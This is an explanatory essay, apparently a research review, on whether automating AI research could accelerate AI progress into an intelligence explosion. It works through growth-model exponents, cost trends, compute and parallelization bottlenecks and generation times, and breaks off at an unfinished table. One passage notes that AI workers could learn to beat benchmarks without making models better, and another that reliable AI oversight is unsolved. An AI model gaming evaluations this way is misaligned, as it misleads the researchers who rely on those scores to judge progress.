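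The first system to meet the threshold will probably be one of the most expensive models ever run, so the falling price of older abilities is a poor guide to its initial cost. After that, the price of meeting the threshold falls too. Suppose the first such system needs $10 million of compute to do a month of expert work that a person would do for $20,000. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the AI would match the person's price in 2.4 years. If it fell 5-fold a year, that would take 3.9 years. On this evidence, a developer could have one expert-level AI worker well before it could afford to run many copies.

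The decline in cost also slows over time. Averaged over Epoch AI's five benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter (5-fold a year) two years later. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If they are right, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profits. A developer running its own workers would gain less from that part of the fall, because it pays the cost of the hardware and not the market price.

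These prices share the weaknesses of exam-style benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that a multiple-choice science test doesn't cover everything AI can do, so a score can become cheaper without useful work becoming equally cheap. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that users buy a whole product, whose price need not follow the cost of one ability. A series tracking the price of a finished, accepted piece of research would be the most useful for judging the compression claim, and benchmark prices can't replace it.

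### How many agents companies actually run

According to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents work at one time on its main internal platform. If each wrote 60 tokens a second without pause, they would produce about 156 billion tokens a day, less than 1% of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI. That is about 310,000 worker-equivalents if a working day takes 500,000 tokens, or about 19,000 if it takes 8 million. Both figures are probably too high, because agents spend some of their time waiting.

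The comparison is loose because it sets one company's internal platform against another company's whole supply, but a gap this large still needs an explanation. Part of the gap arises because AI companies use much of their hardware to serve customers, and part because people have to find suitable tasks for the agents and check their work. If each of 7 million worker-equivalents needed half an hour of human attention a day, supervising them would take about 440,000 full-time workers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies together employed about 10,000 people.

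## Calculating how much an AI workforce would speed up AI research

An AI company can use its AI workers to improve AI. If they find a way to run a model with half as much computation, the company can run twice as many workers on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for the next improvement. A better training method has a similar effect, producing more capable workers with the same hardware. Neither improvement needs a new factory or data centre, so this cycle could repeat quickly.

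Each round of improvement is harder to find than the last, since researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and this works against the feedback. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback could overcome this once AI automates AI research. Two numbers determine whether it would.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

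d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software. If this year's software matches last year's performance with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. *E* is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The left-hand side is the rate at which *A* rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41%, because some duplicate each other's work and others wait for a colleague's result. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before.

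Under full automation, if the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips support twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Chan and colleagues have to assume the same relationship for improvements in training, which they call potentially questionable. Better training makes each worker more capable without increasing the number of workers, and nobody knows whether a model trained with twice the effective compute can do the work of two copies of its predecessor.

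With *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

The ratio *r* = λ/β determines how the growth rate changes as the software improves. If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises. The growth rate stays constant if *r* equals 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

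The ratio also applies without full automation. When research labour grows steadily, software quality doubles *r* times each time labour doubles, so researchers can estimate *r* from the history of human research.

### The same calculation with high and low returns

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level. A tenfold pace requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives

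4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ. Everything else stays the same, including the amount of compute.

| | *r* = 1.39 (λ = 1.40) | *r* = 1 (λ = 1.01) | *r* = 0.70 (λ = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
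| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 41 months | 107 months |
| Pace afterwards | 11 times today's | Today's | 15% of today's |

AI does all the research in all three columns, but in the last column machines design better machines more and more slowly. Full automation is therefore not enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion, although Good thought one would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

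The first column can't go on for long either. Its doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would then be infinite. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually drop below 1 because progress will run into computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The tenfold pace in the example requires *r* to stay at 1.39 while software becomes more than 350 times as efficient. Gains of that size have happened before, though that doesn't show that another is possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years.

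The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which *r* alone doesn't determine. If both were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17. Existing data provide much less information about λ and β separately than about their ratio, so the 17-month estimate is less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate.

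### Where the estimates of r come from

Both exponents are averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared the growth in that number with earlier estimates of how fast the field's software had improved.

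Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models, where the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which include both progress that fades quickly and progress that accelerates sharply. λ and β are hard to separate because the data on software progress in each field was a single average growth rate, not a series of yearly measurements. Ho and Whitfill call their estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, because they would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

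They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold. In natural logarithms, these growth rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight:

*r* ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

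This is just below the threshold, whereas estimates for language models based on paper counts put *r* well above it. The measure of research effort is therefore enough to change the prediction from acceleration to a gradual slowdown.

Each measure of effort leaves out some relevant research. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which was developed largely in computer vision, but a count of language papers omits the people who developed it. OpenAI's staff numbers omit the academics whose work OpenAI used. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than company research. If so, including it would lower the measured growth in effort, and the same software progress would imply a higher *r*.

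Other considerations also suggest a higher estimate. Most estimates count only improvements in the first and largest stage of training, and omit gains from later training and from better tools around the model. If a thousand mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, an improvement in ability may also be worth more than the one-for-one growth rule implies.

The most important reason to expect a lower value is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help a lot at large scale but only a little at small scale. Some of the progress that seems to come from research effort may therefore have come from more compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI workers multiply while the compute for experiments stays fixed, the effective *r* falls to about a third of their estimates, which is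 below 1 in every case. They add that *r* might also be lower if we measured intelligence instead of efficiency, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly.

I would not conclude that the true value probably lies between 1.2 and 1.9, because that range covers only the midpoints of three very wide estimates that share a method, and the same researchers got a lower number from different data. The evidence makes a self-accelerating loop plausible but does not show that one is likely.

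### The jump and the acceleration

The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace. But full automation would add millions of AI workers to a research staff of thousands, so the pace would jump immediately, before the feedback loop had completed a cycle. The size of this jump depends on λ and on how much the workforce grows. Whether the pace then accelerates or fades depends on *r*, so even an enormous jump could fade, and a long acceleration could follow hardly any jump.

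In *Speed-up calculator*, Tom Davidson credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automating AI research would speed up AI progress even if *r* were below 1. The jump is one reason. If *r* is above 1, a jump also makes later gains arrive sooner. With a tenfold jump on the first day, a further tenfold gain would take less than two months, instead of the 17 that Chan and colleagues calculate.

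The growth equation does not help estimate the jump. A thousandfold increase in research labour with λ = 1.40 would multiply the pace by 1000^1.40, or nearly 16,000, so a year's progress would take about half an hour. Ho and Whitfill object that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at the same time. Even with unlimited brilliant researchers, somebody has to run experiments and wait for them to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

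It is more useful to assume a jump and calculate what follows. The next table does this for *r* = 0.70, with the same exponents as before. The entries show how many years' worth of software progress at today's pace would happen in each year after full automation if the company added no compute.

| Jump in pace on the first day | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
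| 3 times | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30 times | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

So with *r* at 0.7, a company could make several years of progress in one year, but most of the benefit would then be over. The second year never brings more than 1.25 years of progress, however large the jump, because a bigger jump uses up the accessible improvements sooner. Someone who saw only the first year could easily mistake the jump for the start of an intelligence explosion. A better sign of an explosion would be each doubling taking less time than the last.

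Making three years of progress in the first year requires a jump of about eightfold. With λ at 0.71, that takes a workforce about 19 times as effective as the old one. This looks easy to reach if the number of workers grows from thousands to millions, so the result depends less on the number of workers than on whether they would all have something useful to do. If they were held up by a shortage of chips for experiments or by the time training runs take, the jump could be much smaller.

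The speed-up also depends on the pace it is compared with. AI workers will presumably do a growing share of the research before they do all of it. If they have already tripled the pace just before they take over the rest, a pace eight times that of human researchers alone is less than three times the previous month's. The company will also have made many of the easy improvements already. A large total speed-up could then arrive over several years without a sudden jump.

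Finally, the table covers only software progress. If software accounts for half of AI progress and added compute for the other half, as Davidson assumes, 3.4 years of software progress and one year of compute growth amount to 2.2 years of AI progress.

Davidson's calculator leaves out the first-day jump and estimates a lasting speed-up when *r* is below 1. Unlike the table, it assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. This growth allows for more and better AI workers each year, so progress settles at a steady pace instead of fading.

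A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the number of AI workers grows with both software quality and compute. In the long run, software then grows at *r* times the combined growth rate of the two, or *g* = *r*(*g* + *c*), where *g* is the growth rate of software and *c* that of compute. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = *rc*/(1 − *r*)

With human researchers, whose number grows at rate *l*, the long-run pace is *rl*. Automation thus raises the pace by a factor of (*c*/*l*)/(1 − *r*). The ratio *c*/*l* reflects that companies can add chips faster than people. The multiplier 1/(1 − *r*) comes from the feedback loop, and is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 5 when *r* is 0.8.

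The full calculator also includes the share of research that depends on labour and how much extra training compute improves the researchers. Under Davidson's quick best guesses, software progress would be 3.3 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole 2.1 times as fast. This would be a large change, but far from enough to compress years of progress into months. The speed-up would last only while compute keeps growing, because if companies stop adding chips, *c* is zero and so is the long-run growth rate.

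### Partial automation

People still do part of AI research, so the condition that *r* exceeds 1 doesn't yet apply. Cunningham and colleagues used elasticities to build a condition that works at any level of automation. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In the growth equation, for example, λ is the elasticity of software progress with respect to research labour.

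Their main feedback loop has three links. More efficient algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the links' elasticities, so one weak link can offset several strong ones. For example, if a 1% change in one quantity changes the next by 2%, and a 1% change in that one changes a third by 0.3%, then a 1% change in the first changes the third by 0.6%.

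With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Chan and colleagues assume that, under full automation, a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to effective research labour. The last two terms then multiply to 1, and the condition is again *r* > 1. The product of these terms is usually smaller under partial automation, because some of the research effort comes from people and compute, which do not improve when the algorithms do.

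Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They set the last term to 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They take the 6.5 from the effect of training compute, assuming that better algorithms work just like more compute.

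They found almost no evidence on the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Research effort would have to rise by about 15% for each point on the index. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual increase has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, engineers at Anthropic estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

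Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so the doubling raises it by a little under 50%. With *r* = 1, this improves the algorithms by the same proportion. Each doubling therefore leads to about 0.56 of another doubling, and without more people or chips, the gains from each round of the loop shrink toward zero.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort also grows by less than engineers' productivity, because research depends on compute as well as labour. For both reasons, the loop is weaker than 0.56.

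The conclusion is less secure against changes in the other two terms. If *r* were 1.8 instead of 1, the loop would already be strong enough at 9% a point, and 1.8 is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 does not independently support the low estimate of 0.96, because both come from dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, and Whitfill is an author of both papers.

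An average over 16 points can also understate the recent gain. If AI made no difference to productivity over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold. That assumption is extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Early language models were of no use to researchers, so the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 raised research productivity very little, whereas the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it a lot.

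Their other sign of a strengthening loop is that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In their model, how strongly research effort responds to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers, multiplied by the value of better workers relative to more workers. An older study implies that this relative value is 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold of 0.15, running AI workers would have to take up at least half of research spending if the relative value is 0.3, and practically all of it if the value is 0.15. No company publishes this share. It is probably still small, but the 100-fold increase at OpenAI shows that it can change quickly.

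The loop could also pass the threshold and then weaken again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and they expect spurts because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI workers make one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, and the other process now uses 99% of the compute. A spurt can also end because a process has little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

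One experiment suggests that a company can't get steady progress just by buying more work from the AI agents it already has. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Progress by human contributors costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns fall much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model.

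Cunningham and colleagues' model also includes slower feedback loops that run through the economy. Better AI models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI models. Such a loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop stayed too weak to do so alone, but chips and data centres take time to build.

Writing for METR, two of the researchers who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A company could narrow this uncertainty by giving some research teams the new AI model and others the previous one, keeping their compute equal, and comparing what they achieve.

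## Adjusting the calculation for bottlenecks

In the growth equation, adding AI workers speeds up research without limit. Real research also needs chips for experiments, time for the experiments to finish, training data and, for now, people. Any of these can become a bottleneck, which is an input that more AI workers cannot increase or a step they cannot speed up.

### Tasks that resist automation

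Suppose AI workers do 80% of the work on a project in no time at all. People need as long as before for the other 20%, so the project takes a fifth of the time, a 5-fold speed-up. If the AI workers do 95%, the limit is 20-fold. The general formula, Amdahl's law, comes from computer design, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

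Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *S* is how many times faster AI does it.

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

For a whole company, even the 5-fold limit assumes that people can move to the work that remains. Suppose AI takes over the coding at a company where 80 people write code and 20 choose experiments. If the 80 coders can choose experiments just as well as the other 20, the company can run five times as many projects. Otherwise, the 20 can handle no more projects than before, so the company finishes the same number with a smaller wage bill.

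Research judgement is a likely candidate for the part that remains. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that a model whose ideas are 90% as good as the best researchers' would supply none of the ideas a company tests. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers had this weakness, since they could run experiments but dropped their best ideas. Chan and colleagues cite contrary evidence that, in some situations, AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking, but picking the better of several ideas is easier than directing a project for months.

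Checking AI work may also be a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that once AI does most work, people's capacity to verify it will limit growth, according to a summary in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (Clark, in *Import AI 447*). Clark suspects that AI wrote some of the paper's theory, but the concern about verification doesn't depend on that theory. If each day of AI work again needs half an hour of human attention, people who spend all their time checking can approve 16 times as much work as they could do themselves. For a 100-fold increase, they would have to check each day of AI work in less than five minutes.

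AI workers could remove this limit by checking one another's work, if their checks were reliable. Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight by AI is an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Checks that miss errors could also slow research later, when other work depends on a false result.

The best reply to the bottleneck objection is that the share of work left to people may shrink. If people do 20% of the work this year and that share halves every year, the limit on the speedup rises from 5-fold to 10-fold, 20-fold and then 40-fold. Progress could keep accelerating even if AI never did all the work. If the human share stopped falling at 5%, the limit would stay at 20-fold.

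*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for this kind of acceleration. In its model, progress or automation in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help people design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. A second feedback loop runs through the economy, as in Cunningham and colleagues' model. In the plain version of the condition given in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, every dollar spent on running AI models must ultimately return more than a dollar in output.

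Davidson and colleagues model both software and hardware research and find that fast enough automation could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if there are some tasks that AI can't yet do. They don't show that automation will be fast enough, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest. The result also depends partly on hardware, which takes years to manufacture and install.

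Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lists three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Companies could measure the bottlenecks by recording how many hours people spend on each finished project of a given kind. If those hours kept halving every year, the limit on the speedup would keep rising. If they levelled off, the tasks people still did would show where the bottleneck was.

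### Compute for experiments

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a million AI workers could easily have more ideas than their company has the compute to test. How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. The two are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when careful planning lets a team learn from one experiment what used to take five. They are complements if extra labour is of little use without extra compute, just as a second driver is of little use without a second car.

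Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In a standard formula, effective research effort is

*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *K* is compute for research, *L* is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. The table shows what happens if labour grows a thousandfold, compute stays fixed, and both start at 1 with equal weight.

| σ | Relationship | Research effort grows by a factor of |
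|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 |
| 1 | Borderline | 32 |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is below 1, software alone can't produce an explosion unless each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If improvements did get easier to find, a human staff of constant size could also produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires the returns to research effort, *r*, multiplied by labour's weight, to exceed 1.

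They estimated σ from how much compute AI companies bought per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the past decade. When the relative price of compute halves, a company with a σ of 2.58 buys about six times as much compute per employee, while a company with a σ of 0 buys the same amount as before. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

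The first version of the analysis treats all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it implies that the two are almost perfect complements. The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Each computing operation became cheaper, but the price of an experiment near the size of the largest model rose faster than wages.

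Neither estimate settles the question. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-full-size experiments the same for every company and year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate rests on better data but doesn't account for the growth of models. Whitfill and Wu also note that adding training compute to the calculation changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate were right.

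Inference Magazine points out that AI researchers and experiments compete for the same chips. It guesses that about 60% of an AI company's compute serves customers and only 10% goes to experiments. It argues that if AI researchers take part of that 10% and their ideas are no better than those of the best people, the company should not run any copies of them.

In the same article, a researcher then at Google DeepMind guessed that the company's Gemini programme would go about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. If that is right, giving AI workers a tenth of the compute used for experiments would slow research by about 7%, and the workers would have to make the remaining experiments 8% more productive to compensate. If they took half the compute, they would have to make the remaining experiments 62% more productive.

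AI workers might achieve the 8% without brilliant ideas, by catching bugs before a run or stopping hopeless runs early. They may also be cheap compared with the experiments. Inference Magazine estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs roughly $1.6 billion a year, or $44 per chip per day, so a one-day experiment on 100 chips costs about $4,400. At GPT-5's prices, a day of AI work costs $5 to $80, depending on how many tokens it uses. The argument for running no copies is much stronger if the first expert-level model costs a hundred times as much, because a day of its work could then cost more than the experiment.

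### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills and 30 times the thinking speed. Cognitive labour would be 900 times as large, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The scenario leaves out Inference Magazine's problem because the copies got their own chips.

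Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Their estimates of the speed-up, calculated from the times they gave, were as follows:

| Researcher | One large project | Three to five years of AI progress | Ten or more years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | No estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | No estimate | 20 |
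| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 | 5 to 10 |

The researchers disagreed most about how much careful thought can get out of the same chips. One expected better allocation of people and chips to speed up a project 10- to 100-fold, while another expected 5%. One thought running experiments at a smaller scale would help by a factor of ten, and another thought it would help by 5%. One of them warned that small tests can mislead. Training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2, so a team that tested it on GPT-2 could have rejected it.

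These are guesses by five people whom the interviewers knew professionally, and they predate today's coding agents. Still, a 2- to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to a λ between 0.10 and 0.44, far below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used in the growth model for their 17-month calculation. The comparison is rough because the researchers were judging all AI progress, not just software. But if λ were 0.44 and nothing else changed, *r* would also be about 0.44, and the initial jump would fade.

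A company could test the relationship directly by giving some research teams ten times as many AI workers, others ten times as much compute, and others both. If the extra workers helped only the teams with extra compute, workers and compute would be complements. The company could also use past records to find, for each improvement it has adopted, the smallest experiment that correctly predicted the effect at full scale. If those experiments have grown in step with the largest models, compute is likely to be a severe bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI workers might find ways to extrapolate more.

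### Dividing the work

Even with unlimited chips, a million workers may not be able to divide the work of one research programme. One of Forethought's interviewees feared that they might "just create more work for each other" by having to review everyone's code. Copies of the same model may also have the same ideas.

Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose a project consists of 100 steps that each take a day, and ten of them must happen one after another. One worker needs 100 days. Ten workers can finish in ten days if they divide the other steps well, but adding more workers doesn't make it any faster. Ten copies that work 12 times as fast would need 20 hours. If each of the ten sequential steps also includes a six-hour experiment, the project takes at least two and a half days, however fast the copies think.

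Ho and Whitfill found that the standard growth equation lacks a limit of this kind, and Phil Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) adds one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that forecasts from the standard model rely on past growth rates. But Chan and colleagues point out that the historical tests of such models involved growth of a few percent a year.

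Data on small increases in the workforce are a poor guide to the effect of a huge one. Let *N* be the size of the workforce relative to today's. In one model, the pace of research relative to today's is *N*^0.7. In another, it is 4.33*N*/(*N* + 3.33), which can never exceed 4.33. Both predict that research would go 1.62 times as fast if the workforce doubled, so an economist who had only seen small increases could easily fail to distinguish them. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, the first model predicts that research would go 126 times as fast, and the second only 4.3 times.

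Trammell's point doesn't rule out a large speed-up. The limit applies to what researchers can do at once, and a discovery can raise many new questions for them to study in parallel. AI workers may also coordinate better than people. One interviewee thought that much of a human company's effort goes into questionable activities or is held up by busy executives, and that a company of AI workers might avoid this. Sharing the same model could also make it easier for copies to work together.

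To find when extra copies stop speeding up research, a company could give the same open-ended research programme to separate groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and compare their progress after a month. Each group would need enough compute that no agent had to wait for chips. If 10,000 agents achieved little more than 1,000 did, adding copies would have stopped helping, and any further speed-up would have to come from faster or more capable agents.

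### Time per round

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation of AI has to train the next one from scratch, there can be only about four generations a year, however many AI workers take part.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what this does to the mathematics. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord instead gives every trip around the loop a length, which he calls the generation time. He then asks when capability would pass every finite level before some fixed date, the most extreme form of runaway growth. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ is the improvement it brings, this happens only if

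Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

This kind of runaway growth requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a limited time and their gains to add up without limit. If the first round takes 90 days and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 180 days. If instead the second round takes a half of 90 days, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but too slowly. A hundred of them take 15 months, a thousand take 22 months, and the total keeps growing without limit. Runaway growth is also impossible if rounds have any minimum length, however large the gains in each round become.

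Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that a round of AI improvement can take. Some rounds are fast, such as an agent rewriting the software tools around it in seconds, but they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He expects these fast rounds to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Developing better training methods takes months per round, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology would take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, settle at a fast exponential pace when they could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

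This weakens the case for infinite progress, which hardly anyone in the debate expects literally. It is a much weaker argument against compressing years of progress into months. The 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' calculation means a 1.6-fold gain every three months. With four rounds a year, a company could make three years of software progress in one if each round brought a 4-fold gain. Making ten years of progress in one would require a gain of about 100-fold per round. Ord's theorem allows both, but 100-fold gains in every round are hard to believe.

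Chan and colleagues suggest avoiding a full retraining by repeatedly improving the same model with further training after the first, long stage. More efficient training would also shorten the long stage. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could reproduce a model that took 90 days in nine, but the model would be no better. The more of an efficiency gain the company uses to finish sooner, the less it can use to train a better model.

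Nobody has direct evidence of how much these workarounds help. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Reporting only doubling times would not be enough, because they can shrink while each round takes as long as before. It would also help to know how much of the improvement between two models came from the long first stage. If nearly all of it came from later, faster training, a three-month first stage would matter much less.

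### Data and feedback

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text for training will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a partial substitute in training a model on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. This works because a program can verify a proof or run a test in seconds. Parts of AI research are similar, because an agent that changes the training code can soon measure whether a small model trains faster.

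Other parts are much harder to check. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Inference Magazine, observes that it used to be obvious which of two models was better, because one won more chess games or predicted proteins more accurately. Judging whether a general-purpose model has improved is vaguer and slower. Researchers fall back on benchmarks, which AI workers could learn to beat without making the model much better. Outside AI, one of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that robotics and controlling fusion reactors require data from the physical world, which arrives slowly no matter how much thinking is available.

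How much this limits the loop depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to problems that nobody can check quickly. A developer could test this by training models only on checkable problems, then having experts judge their work on research questions with no automatic score. If the experts' ratings rose in step with the automatic scores over several generations, data would be a weak bottleneck for AI research. If the ratings levelled off, AI workers would improve quickly at programming but not at deciding what to study. Ord makes the related point that even unlimited compute might not produce an AI system that does well on tasks where nothing can rate its output reliably.

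### When the frictions combine

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term "lossy self-improvement" for the view that such frictions compound. If five mild frictions each weakened the feedback loop by 10%, 59% of its strength would remain, which would lower an *r* of 1.39 to 0.82.

That calculation can easily count the same slowdown twice. The estimates of λ already include the effort that past researchers duplicated, so only the extra duplication in a much larger workforce should count as a new loss. Some delays also overlap. If people check last month's results while the next experiment runs, the checking adds no time.

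A better way to combine bottlenecks is to follow one research cycle from start to finish. In the hypothetical example below, a cycle takes people 100 days: 45 for coding and analysis, 15 for deciding what to do, 30 for waiting on experiments and 10 for checking. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Length of the cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
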